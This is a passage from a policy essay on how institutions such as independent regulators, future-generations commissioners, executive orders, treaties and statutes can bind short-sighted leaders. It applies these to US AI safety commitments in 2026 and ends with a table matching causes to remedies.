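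Independent regulators can also counter politicians' focus on the next election. Many countries have moved control of interest rates from ministers to independent central banks to prevent the pre-election stimulus that Nordhaus described. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. The public's dislike of inflation may explain part of this, since it could lead to both an independent bank and stable prices. An agency's independence also depends on whether anyone can stop a president from overriding it. In 2025 Donald Trump dismissed members of several American agencies that Congress had designed to be independent.

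### Bodies that speak for future people

Some parliaments have created offices to represent people who are too young to vote or not yet born. These offices try to make neglect of the future visible, so that it is more likely to hurt politicians at the next election.

Wales has the most ambitious law, the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, which requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. It also created a commissioner who can review their work and make recommendations but can't block their decisions. In 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled a motorway that the commissioner had opposed, though he also cited its cost, so it is hard to say how much the law mattered. The Auditor General for Wales concluded in 2025 that the Act had made a difference but had not driven the change across public services that its supporters intended.

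Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Its 17 members study long-term questions and prepare parliament's reply to the report on the future that each government must submit. Koskimaa and Raunio (2020), in *Encouraging a Longer Time Horizon*, found that the committee let its members think beyond the next election but had little direct influence on legislation.

Hungary's commissioner for future generations, who took office in 2008, could investigate complaints and intervene in court cases about the environment. A new government with a two-thirds majority abolished the separate office from 2012 and gave its work to a deputy of the general ombudsman, who had weaker powers. Israel also had such a commissioner, who could ask for time to examine bills, but its parliament did not replace him when his term ended in 2006.

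Of these four bodies, those that could obstruct the government disappeared and the advisory ones survived. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that an office of this kind needs constitutional protection before it gets the power to obstruct. None of the four had a say over war or weapons.

### Commitments that outlast the leader

A country can also bind its future leaders in advance. The form of the commitment determines how easily the next one can escape it.

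The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, is a voluntary pledge. Its one-page text sets out four kinds of checks on the companies, including outside audits and supervision by independent board members (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way of enforcing it.

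In December the companies agreed on deadlines, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It must also announce how it will introduce controls that keep the models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

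Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire one on 30 December, meet the hiring deadline, and still have no findings a year later.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves questions open. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that it needs binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. Still, a pledge is faster than legislation. On the day the companies signed, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the election. A later law could also build on audits that begin now.

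But even if all six companies kept every promise in the accord, one leader's time horizon could still determine how fast the country races. The commitments concern the companies' safety work and don't limit President Trump, who, Basu writes, increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy.

The next president could lose interest in the accord, and the companies could drop it. An executive order binds the government more firmly, but only until a president revokes it. Under an order that Joe Biden issued in 2023, AI companies had to tell the government how their models had done in safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). In June 2026 Trump signed an order directing officials to design a framework for giving the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, according to De Mooy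 (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. His successor could revoke that order just as quickly.

Ratifying a treaty requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate, but presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and in 2019 Trump withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Reagan had signed in his last term. Congress can make leaving harder. A 2023 law forbids a president to leave NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. An AI treaty backed by a similar law would bind a successor better than a treaty or a law alone. A treaty is also the only form of commitment described here that would restrain a rival as well.

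A statute is the strongest ordinary commitment, because a president can't repeal it without Congress. Suppose the next president has an even chance of wanting to end a safety rule, and Congress would agree three times out of ten. An executive order would then have a 50 per cent chance of surviving, and a statute an 85 per cent chance. The real difference is probably smaller, since new presidents often take office with a Congress that supports them.

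*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also have overridden state laws on AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three later bills that would leave stronger state laws in place, preserving a check that no president controls. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before any advanced model is released.

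A president who wanted to race could still leave the law unenforced by appointing a secretary of commerce who approved everything, and could dismiss one who refused. To bind the next president in practice, the law would need to give the regulator's head a fixed term and protection from dismissal, secure the regulator's funding, require it to publish its test results, and let outsiders sue when it ignores them. The courts would have to uphold the protection from dismissal. Congress could also require its own vote before the government overrides a finding that a model is dangerous.

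A president in his last term gives up little by signing such a law, since it would mostly restrict his successors. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalize what the administration already does, so Trump should give up even less by signing it. But according to Duball, he still opposed legislation in September.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| What seems to drive the gamble | Remedy that acts on it | How it can fail |
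| --- | --- | --- |
| The leader will not live to see the late losses | Consent from people with longer to live | They owe him their jobs and give in |
| He hopes AI will extend his life | Consent before each irreversible step, and research on other treatments | The rule misses the step that matters, or the research is too slow for him |
| He fears prison or death if he falls | Safe exile that lapses if he attacks | He doubts the promise, and his victims get no justice |
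| He has ruled for decades and nobody can stop him | A term limit, adopted before he becomes entrenched | He abolishes it |
| He is in his last term and no longer fears voters | Consent of the legislature, and a party that must win the next election | The party is loyal to him or expects to lose anyway |
| Prevention will not pay off before the next election | An independent regulator with secure funding | A later government dismisses its head or cuts its budget |
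| He wants a triumph for his legacy | A statute that requires safety tests and limits his power to waive them | He vetoes it or appoints a regulator who approves everything |
| He fears that a rival will race | A treaty with inspections, backed by a statute | The rival cheats, or either side withdraws |
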